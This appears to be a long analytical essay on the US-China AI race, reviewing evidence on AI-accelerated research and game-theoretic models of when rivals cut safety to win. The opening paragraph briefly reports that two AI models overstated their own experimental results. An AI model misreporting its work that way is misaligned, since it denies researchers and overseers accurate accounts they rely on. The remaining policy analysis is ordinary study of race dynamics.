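AI still does poorly when it has to do the research alone. For Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed them rejected both answers.

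These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them, and because METR saw newer models than Epoch tested. But Epoch's test covered only one method and the other study covered only two questions, so neither shows how long human researchers will remain necessary.

A research speed-up from AI, however large, makes a lead self-reinforcing only if the leader gains more from it than the follower. Chinese researchers can speed up their own work by using Chinese models or buying access to American ones. The leader's extra gain comes from its newest models, especially unreleased ones, which can speed up its research but which followers cannot distil. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it could not measure how much more the leader gains.

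It is also unclear whether the leader can keep its discoveries from followers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. This should encourage followers, because algorithms are easier to copy than data centres.

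But a copied algorithm may be less useful to a follower with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Developers also need computing power to find improvements, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A lead based on algorithms is probably easier to erode than one based on chips, though the two are hard to separate.

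### Signs that a gap is no longer stable

One strong release is weak evidence of a lasting change, since the measured gap swings with every big launch. A change that persists through several releases on both sides is stronger evidence.

The gap in ability can also widen much faster than the lag in months. Suppose that the leader in the simple model doubles its speed and the follower's own speed stays the same. After a year, the gap in ability has grown from 6 months of progress at the old speed to almost 14. The follower is only about 7 calendar months behind, because the leader now makes twice as much progress each month. On Epoch's index, a seven-month lag is worth about 8 points at the old American pace of 14 points a year and about 16 points at twice that pace. The difference in points is therefore worth tracking as well as the lag.

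| What to watch | The gap is probably widening if | The gap is probably closing if |
|---|---|---|
| Difference on a fixed scale of ability | It grows over several releases | It shrinks over several releases, on private tests too |
| Time between the follower's major releases | It lengthens while the leader's does not | It shortens without smaller improvements |
| Copying | Safeguards hold and the follower slows | Followers get round the safeguards, or keep pace without copying |
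| Computing power for development | The leader's advantage grows | Chinese chips sustain large training runs |
| AI's effect on research | The leader speeds up more than the follower, and more so as its lead grows | Both have similar tools and speed up equally |
| Unreleased models | The leader keeps better models internal for longer | The follower has strong unreleased models of its own |

The items in the last two rows are the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers initial data on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. With comparable figures from its rivals, including Chinese labs, outsiders could tell whether the speed-up is shared.

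In December 2026, more of these signs pointed to a widening gap between the United States and China than to a closing one. Z.AI was behind schedule, Moonshot was at risk of losing its foreign computing power, and Anthropic was speeding up. The lag had not clearly changed. But Chinese leaders can see the same signs, and expecting to fall behind can give them a motive to attack even before any test shows a wider gap.

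## When a close rival leads developers to cut safety

Safety work takes time, and a developer that does more of it may lose to one that does less. Game theorists have built several models of this trade-off, and in most of them a close rival makes developers take more risks. In some, though, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie, because the follower gambles. In the simplest models, each side chooses its level of safety once, at the start. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that these models leave out whether rivals can watch each other and coordinate as the race goes on.

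### How a lead pays for safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if

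s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, confirm it and add that the follower is less careful than the leader, with a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e.

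With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives 0.8, or a 20% chance. If a leader that is ahead by 0.1 were more careful, the follower would overtake it. For example, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. Winning would be worth almost 0.2 to the follower, compared with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if the leader won. When the leader chooses 0.2, both outcomes are worth 0.1 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake.

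In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The lead needed for complete safety, in months, is therefore the enmity multiplied by the number of months that full precautions would take. If they would take six months and the enmity is 0.5, the leader needs a three-month lead. If they would take a year, it needs six months, and a three-month lead is enough for only half the precautions. The leading American companies are at most two or three months apart, so whether the leader's margin is large enough for complete safety depends largely on how much safety work its systems need.

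The formula depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the higher score always wins, so a follower that cuts enough safety is certain to overtake the leader. It also assumes that the leader understands the danger and spends its whole lead on reducing it, which a leader that underestimated the risk would not do. Finally, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, both sides became less careful, because each gained less from its own precautions.

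### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each expects to win half the time. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e). If each team knows only its own capability x, the answer is s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk. If both capabilities are public, they affect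 safety only through the gap between them.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safest in every case when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make a win it would have had anyway more dangerous.

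When capabilities are public, teams that find they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, but teams that find they are close cut it however capable they are. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, which is why public knowledge is so much worse in the bottom row. In the top row, most teams are weak enough to cut safety if they know only their own capability, and public knowledge helps by showing some leaders that they are safely ahead. Armstrong and colleagues stress in their abstract that information increases the danger, but they acknowledge this exception in the text.

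More teams make close finishes more likely. When μ is 2, enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

The case for secrecy is weaker when luck helps decide the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the lower score win sometimes, using the same kind of formula as Roussel and colleagues but with 1/σ replaced by m, the decisiveness of the race. When m is very large, the higher score always wins, as in the original model. When m is close to 0, the result is a coin toss, so developers gain nothing by cutting safety and none of them do. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge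 only if m is above about 6. At that level, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would explain much of the haste. Their other main example, the missile gap, is weaker because building more missiles is different from building less safe ones.

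Americans know more about Chinese AI models than Chinese leaders know about American ones, so none of the three cases describes the two countries well. The models of the race suggest that if American companies revealed their best AI models, both sides could relax if the gap proved wide, but could cut safety if it proved narrow and the race was nearly over.

### Pausing or racing

Governments are more likely to decide whether to pause AI development than to choose a precise safety level, such as 0.4. Roussel and colleagues therefore model two states that each choose between pausing, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85. The 15% risk of catastrophe from racing is their rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

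The states' choices depend on the gap, Δ, the uncertainty, σ, and two other variables. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control of the AI, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. A catastrophe gives both states −C. A pause is possible in this model because a disaster can be many times worse than losing to a bitter enemy, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it is never worse.

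If two equal states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it faces the 15% risk, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two options are worth the same when C is about 1.6, and both states race if C is lower. If C is higher, both can pause if each trusts the other to do so, but a state that expects its rival to race will also race unless C is above about 8.9.

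A gap of 0.2 changes the incentives of the two sides in different ways. Racing against a rival that pauses raises the leader's chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, but raises the follower's from 12% to 38%. The leader therefore pauses at a much lower C than the follower does. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these outcomes:

| Cost of losing control, C | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
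| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues describe these outcomes as four "worlds". Both states race in Preemption and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, both may race or both may pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

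If the leader and the follower both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. The chance is lower in Subversion, because the leader may still win with a safe system. At a gap of 0.2, the follower wins 38% of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6%. At a gap of 0.5, the follower still races but wins only 3% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls below 0.5%. To this extent, the model supports the claim that a wide lead is safer.

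But a small lead can be worse than none. If C is between 1.6 and 3.6, two equal states that trust each other can both pause and avoid the risk entirely. If one of them leads by 0.2, the follower races because it would probably lose if it paused. Whether parity is safer than a small lead therefore depends on whether the states trust each other, which cannot be inferred from the size of the gap.

The thresholds also depend on the other variables. For two equal states, the formulas give:

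| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing carries a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk and gains less speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Greater uncertainty helps because it makes cutting safety less likely to decide the race. Lowering the risk of racing raises the C needed to make a pause possible, but once a pause is possible, it reduces the trust needed to sustain it.

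In practice, leaders' choices depend on how high they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see it as high, citing warnings by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments have since founded. This evidence shows that governments take the risk seriously enough to study it, but not that they would rather lose the race than run a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model also assumes that C is the same for both states, but a pause could fail if only one of them were worried.

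### When neither side is ahead

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about equal rivals: no catastrophe is bad enough to deter them. Suppose that two states could both deploy AGI now. It is worth V, works safely with probability π and costs I to deploy. If it fails, both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

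other state: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Each state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I.

For example, if V is 40, π is 0.8, D is 200 and I is 10, the state that deploys first expects to lose 18 and the other expects to lose 40, so both want to be first. If D doubles to 400, the expected losses are 58 and 80, and deploying first is still better by 22. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". A larger D enlarges this region because more deployments have an expected loss while the incentive to be first stays the same.

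The conclusion depends on what happens if a state waits. In Tan's model, its rival deploys instead, with the same risk of disaster. If nobody deployed when a state waited, the state would lose nothing by waiting, and an expected loss of 18 would be a good reason to do so. That is why Tan thinks fear of destruction worked better in the nuclear standoff, where a state that held back could expect to survive. The model by Roussel and colleagues also lets rivals pause together, so a large enough C can stop them.

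Tan's assumption is most realistic at the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy. Earlier on, if the leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, it can wait until deployment is worth the risk. Late in the race, however, verification could also show the follower that the leader is about to finish, and the follower might then rush out an unsafe system.

The model also assumes that both states' systems are equally safe. If each state believes its own is safer, it has more reason to hurry the worse a disaster would be. In the example, if each thinks its rival's AGI has only a 0.7 probability of working safely, the advantage of deploying first rises from 22 to 42, and to 62 if D doubles. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to hurry. In the original example, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives at least 44% of the prize.

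### Repeated decisions

States usually have more than one chance to decide how fast to go. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a single decision and then repeat it. Two equal countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below 0.5, of finishing first.

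Accelerating against a rival that does not is therefore worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the gain from accelerating is greater than the shared cost c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, both can keep to the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 20, so a shared cost of 10 does not prevent a race.

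In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability q, and the countries decide again if it does not. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AI developed along the way is equally profitable at either pace, the condition for mutual restraint becomes

c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the same numbers, restraint now holds as long as q is below 50%. A country that accelerates gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Agreements should therefore be easier to keep while AGI seems far away, and harder to keep if accelerating also earns more money from ordinary AI products.

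The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. In this model, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the competition worse, and cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared risks that build up over time.

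The RAND model has no capability gap. If it had one, the follower would probably have more to gain from accelerating than the leader. Once the follower accelerated, the leader would too, because the model assumes that one country's acceleration imposes the full cost c on both. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader has a reason to hold back even then, because it will probably win and its own AI will be safe. So a leader's restraint is useful only if the danger comes mainly from the winner's system, since a lead offers no protection against a reckless follower that can cause a catastrophe without winning.

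### When the follower is the bigger danger

In the models so far, a more capable team is no better at making a given system safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) assume instead that states learn to use a technology more safely as they learn to make it more powerful. Their model has three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level, a state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

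In one example, deploying the most powerful version a developer has carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying the version one level below carries a 1% risk. A follower at the first level has only the basic version, so deploying it carries an 11% risk. If the follower catches up to the second level, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk. A hostile follower with a fair chance of winning will deploy rather than wait, so the race becomes safer if it catches up.

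The result reverses when enmity is moderate or the basic version is unlikely to succeed. The follower then waits, and the danger begins when it catches up and both states deploy. If enmity or the basic version's chance of success is even lower, both states wait until they have mastered the technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, also links recklessness to falling behind.

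Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately if its disaster risk is below about 17%, but hold back at first if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop waiting. Cutting it further would make a disaster less likely, since the states would already be deploying immediately.

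These findings depend on how the race ends. A state can win from behind in any period, and its chance of success with a given version does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. If the follower instead gave up once the gap was wide enough, Stafford and colleagues expect that both sides would probably cut safety most just before that point, when a little extra speed could settle the race.

Whether a tie or a small gap is more dangerous thus depends partly on whether safety comes mainly from time spent on testing or from understanding the technology. Armstrong and colleagues assume it comes from testing, in which case level rivals have the least time to spare. If understanding matters more, the follower is the greater danger because it understands less. AI safety probably needs both. A follower can gain understanding from a leader that publishes its safety methods, but nobody can give it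 more time for testing.

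## How leaders and followers behave as a race goes on

AI companies can see when a rival releases a better AI system, and they can speed up or slow down in response. They may therefore behave differently from developers that choose a safety level once. A developer that falls too far behind can give up, and one that slows down can wait to see whether its rival does the same. Economists began to model such contests in the 1980s as patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets most of the reward. The early models don't include the risk of disaster, so they explain when rivals hurry but not when they cut back on safety. Recent models add a risk of catastrophe that all developers share.

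### When a small lead ends the race

In theory, even a tiny lead can make a rival give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), consider two firms, one of which starts slightly earlier. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and the more experience it has, the more likely it is to make the discovery in the coming month. A firm without a rival could expect a profit, but if both firms carried on to the end, both would expect a loss.

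The early starter eventually has enough experience to expect a profit even against an active rival, and from then on it will never quit. At that point the follower still expects a loss, so it will have to quit. The follower can work this out on the first day, so it drops out at once, however small the lead. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) similarly finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

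If AI development worked like this, a narrow gap would end the race instead of intensifying it. But the argument assumes that two active firms cannot both make money and that the follower can never get ahead. Several AI companies can sell models at the same time, and the leader changes often.

### When the follower can leapfrog

Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways in which a follower can leapfrog the leader. The first is a lucky breakthrough. If the research has two stages, a follower that completes the first stage early becomes the favourite, and the former leader may quit. In AI, a new training method could have this effect. The second is a delay in observing rivals, which lets a follower catch up before the leader can react.

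Their model of delayed observation has a fixed number of steps to the discovery. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step at a low cost or take two steps at more than double that cost. It sees what its rival did in earlier periods but not what the rival is doing now. Suppose that the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. When the leader is three steps from the finish, the formulas give these average efforts:

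| Follower's distance behind | Leader's steps per period | Follower's steps per period |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 2 |
| One step | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Two steps or more | 1 | 0 |

When the firms are level, both sprint, because a firm that went slowly would fall behind and probably lose the race. When the gap is two steps, the follower cannot draw level before the leader notices, so it quits and the leader slows to the cheapest pace. When the gap is one step, each firm has to act unpredictably. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would sprint and catch up. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would no longer need to sprint. In this example, the leader sprints 57% of the time and the follower 11%.

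Sprinting is expensive for level firms. Two firms each four steps from the finish can expect to keep 4 each, while a firm with no rival would keep 16. A larger prize makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but it has no effect once the gap between them reaches two steps. If firms could observe each other almost instantly, they would compete only when exactly level.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers let luck affect how fast each competitor advances. They again find that effort rises as the gap shrinks, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. This fits the claim that close rivals give each other no room to slow down. But it conflicts with the idea that desperation makes a follower try harder, because a follower that expects to lose a patent race saves its money.

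### Competition across industries

Whether competition speeds up innovation depends on how close the competitors are. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that firms at the same technological level innovate to escape competition. Their profits are low while they are level, so moving ahead is worth a lot to them. A firm that is behind gains less by catching up, because it would then face fierce competition.

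The balance between these two effects depends on how strong competition is. Level firms have little reason to move ahead when competition is weak, so many industries stay level, and stronger competition makes them innovate faster. Once competition is fierce, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead, which leaves more industries with a discouraged follower. Innovation should therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, in an upside-down U.

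Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profits were relative to sales. Innovation peaked where profits averaged about 5% of sales. The pattern held when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and antitrust decisions to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. The average distance between leaders and followers also grew with competition, as their theory predicts.

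These industries had no shared risk of catastrophe, and patents measure how much firms invent but not how careful they are. The study still suggests that tied firms tend not to stay tied when competition is fierce. In AI, copying counteracts this by helping followers catch up cheaply.

### Racing towards a shared danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even if the firms pause, the risk lasts until the threshold catches up with the more advanced firm's capability.

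A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both develop at full speed, the profits of both therefore grow at α − β. Two level firms at the threshold can race forever, or they can pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the two options are worth, as multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

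pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose r is 0.3, α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 5. Racing is worth 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05 a year, the same as pacing at 0.10, and 4 at 0.15, which is about a 14% chance of disaster each year.

This comparison does not settle what the firms will do. It shows which outcome they would prefer if they could choose together, but each firm chooses alone. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own. When strategies depend only on the firms' current positions and the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

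| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival takes less of its business. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

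The lower cutoff depends only on the difference between α and β, but the upper one depends on α. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the upper cutoff is 0.20, so at a hazard of 0.15 the firms may race even though both would be better off pacing. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.05, the upper cutoff is 0.125, and at the same hazard only pacing is an equilibrium. The firms in the first example do more damage to each other's profits, so slowing down first is riskier for them.

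Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first pair, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.10, and pacing is the only outcome left at a hazard of 0.15. If the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, firms that care more about the future are also more willing to pace.

But firms can also keep racing because safety is too far behind. At a hazard of 0.15 and with the first pair's profits, the formulas imply that two level firms already past the threshold will stop and wait only if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they race on, because they would lose too much growth while still exposed to the danger. A race is therefore harder to stop if it starts late, when capabilities are already far above what anyone can make safe.

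The firms in this model care only about profits. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

### What a leader does with its lead

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may slow to the speed of safety, pause if it is above the threshold, or race a little further before pausing. Once the firms are level, they pace together. If safety is too far behind, the leader never slows down.

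The follower's sprint is harmless here because of the strong assumption that only the more advanced firm creates danger. Stafford and colleagues assume instead that a less experienced developer is more likely to cause a disaster with the same technology, in which case a sprinting follower would itself be a threat.

Whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the first pair of firms faces a hazard of 0.15, and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of six months of full-speed development. If the leader slows down, the follower catches up after a year. Slowing down is worth 4.57 to the leader if the follower then paces and 3.83 if the follower keeps racing, while racing from the start is worth 4. The leader should slow down only if it trusts the follower to stop racing once they are level.

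A wide lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, which is almost the opposite of the claim that a lead provides slack for safety. In the same example, the leader slows if it is less than about 18 months ahead and races forever if it is further ahead. The leader's profits stay flat while the follower catches up, and the wider the gap, the longer the leader waits for the benefits of pacing together.

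The disagreement comes from different assumptions about why a lead is valuable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead matters only for winning, so the leader can use any surplus for safety without reducing its chance of winning. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the race has no finish line and every month of lead earns money, so using that lead for safety means giving up income. AI companies have both reasons to want a lead. A company that cares mainly about reaching AGI first can use up a comfortable lead on safety, but one that depends on having the best product may not want to.

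### Hidden progress and mistrust

A company that keeps its best model internal gives its rivals less chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, and races from then on. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, a firm that secretly races builds a three-month lead before its rival finds out, and keeps it. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

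The table continues the example with r = 0.3, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. The last two columns follow from the paper's formulas.

| Hazard per year | Equilibria without a lag | A leader on the threshold slows if its lead is below | Pacing survives if the lag is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing only | It never slows | It never survives |
| 0.11 | Racing and pacing | 3 months | 6 months |
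| 0.12 | Racing and pacing | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0.15 | Racing and pacing | 18 months | 38 months |
| 0.18 | Racing and pacing | 39 months | 85 months |
| Above 0.20 | Pacing only | Any length | Any length |

At these rates, a lag of a few weeks, like the one before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would matter only if pacing were barely worthwhile. But if profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times faster, as they might if AI were rapidly improving AI, the 38-month limit would fall to about four months. Companies would then need to know about each other's unreleased models to keep a common pace.

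The model probably understates the problem by assuming that a hidden capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A company that uses a hidden AI system to speed up its own research gains from it immediately, and the system could cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

In the one-shot models, information can increase the danger by revealing how close a rival is. Here, it reveals whether the rival is keeping to the safe speed, which makes restraint less risky. Publishing a test score mainly reveals the gap between rivals, while letting outsiders monitor development reveals a rival's speed. In practice, it is difficult to reveal one without the other.

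*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines trust more closely. In its model, two firms can stop developing but can never restart, and both profit from whatever they have already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would go, and ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if it thought its rival was about to stop.

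If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall behind for a long time before its rival responded. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would then prefer to stop second, so it waits for proof that its rival has stopped.

Matters get worse if each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. When it is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither is willing to stop first. Even faster detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop.

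### Why competing laboratories go so fast

Competing laboratories have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to separate the two. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

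Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which only offsets the loss from receiving the rewards a month later. For a competing laboratory, it is about 0.083, of which 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger to the other laboratories and 0.075 from competing for the prize.

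The extra risk of catastrophe comes partly from the contest between laboratories and partly from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger its research creates. Removing the contest first eliminates about 91% of the extra risk, but removing it after laboratories already count all of the danger eliminates only about 39%. The average is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger responds more strongly to every reason to hurry.

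Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce a race at that speed, so the model's results do not measure how competitive the real race is. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

Close rivals in this model race because each could still get ahead. If every laboratory published its findings at once, all of them would stay exactly level. With no chance of getting ahead, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, and the tie would be safe.

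### How people behave in experimental races

Experiments support only parts of the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of the 1983 model with 94 people in 470 two-player races. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round and paid more for higher effort. If both made some effort, each gained an extra point, as if they had learned from each other.

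Average effort was about 1.7 when the players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers, which is the predicted order. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But many followers two or more steps behind kept spending when they should have given up entirely. Players also tried harder after a round in which both had gained the extra point. Kassab and Xie take this as a sign that learning from a rival encourages investment, though the extra point also showed that the rival was still in the race.

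An older experiment supports the theory less well. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that followers did not give up as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the end, but players in general also invested more as they made progress, so the closeness of the race may not have been the reason.

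Parity may also make cooperation easier, at least early on. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish.

None of these experiments let players trade safety for speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Fernández Domingos and Han in July 2026, analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online for an experiment that did. Players competed in pairs. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at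 the end won 100 points, but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%.

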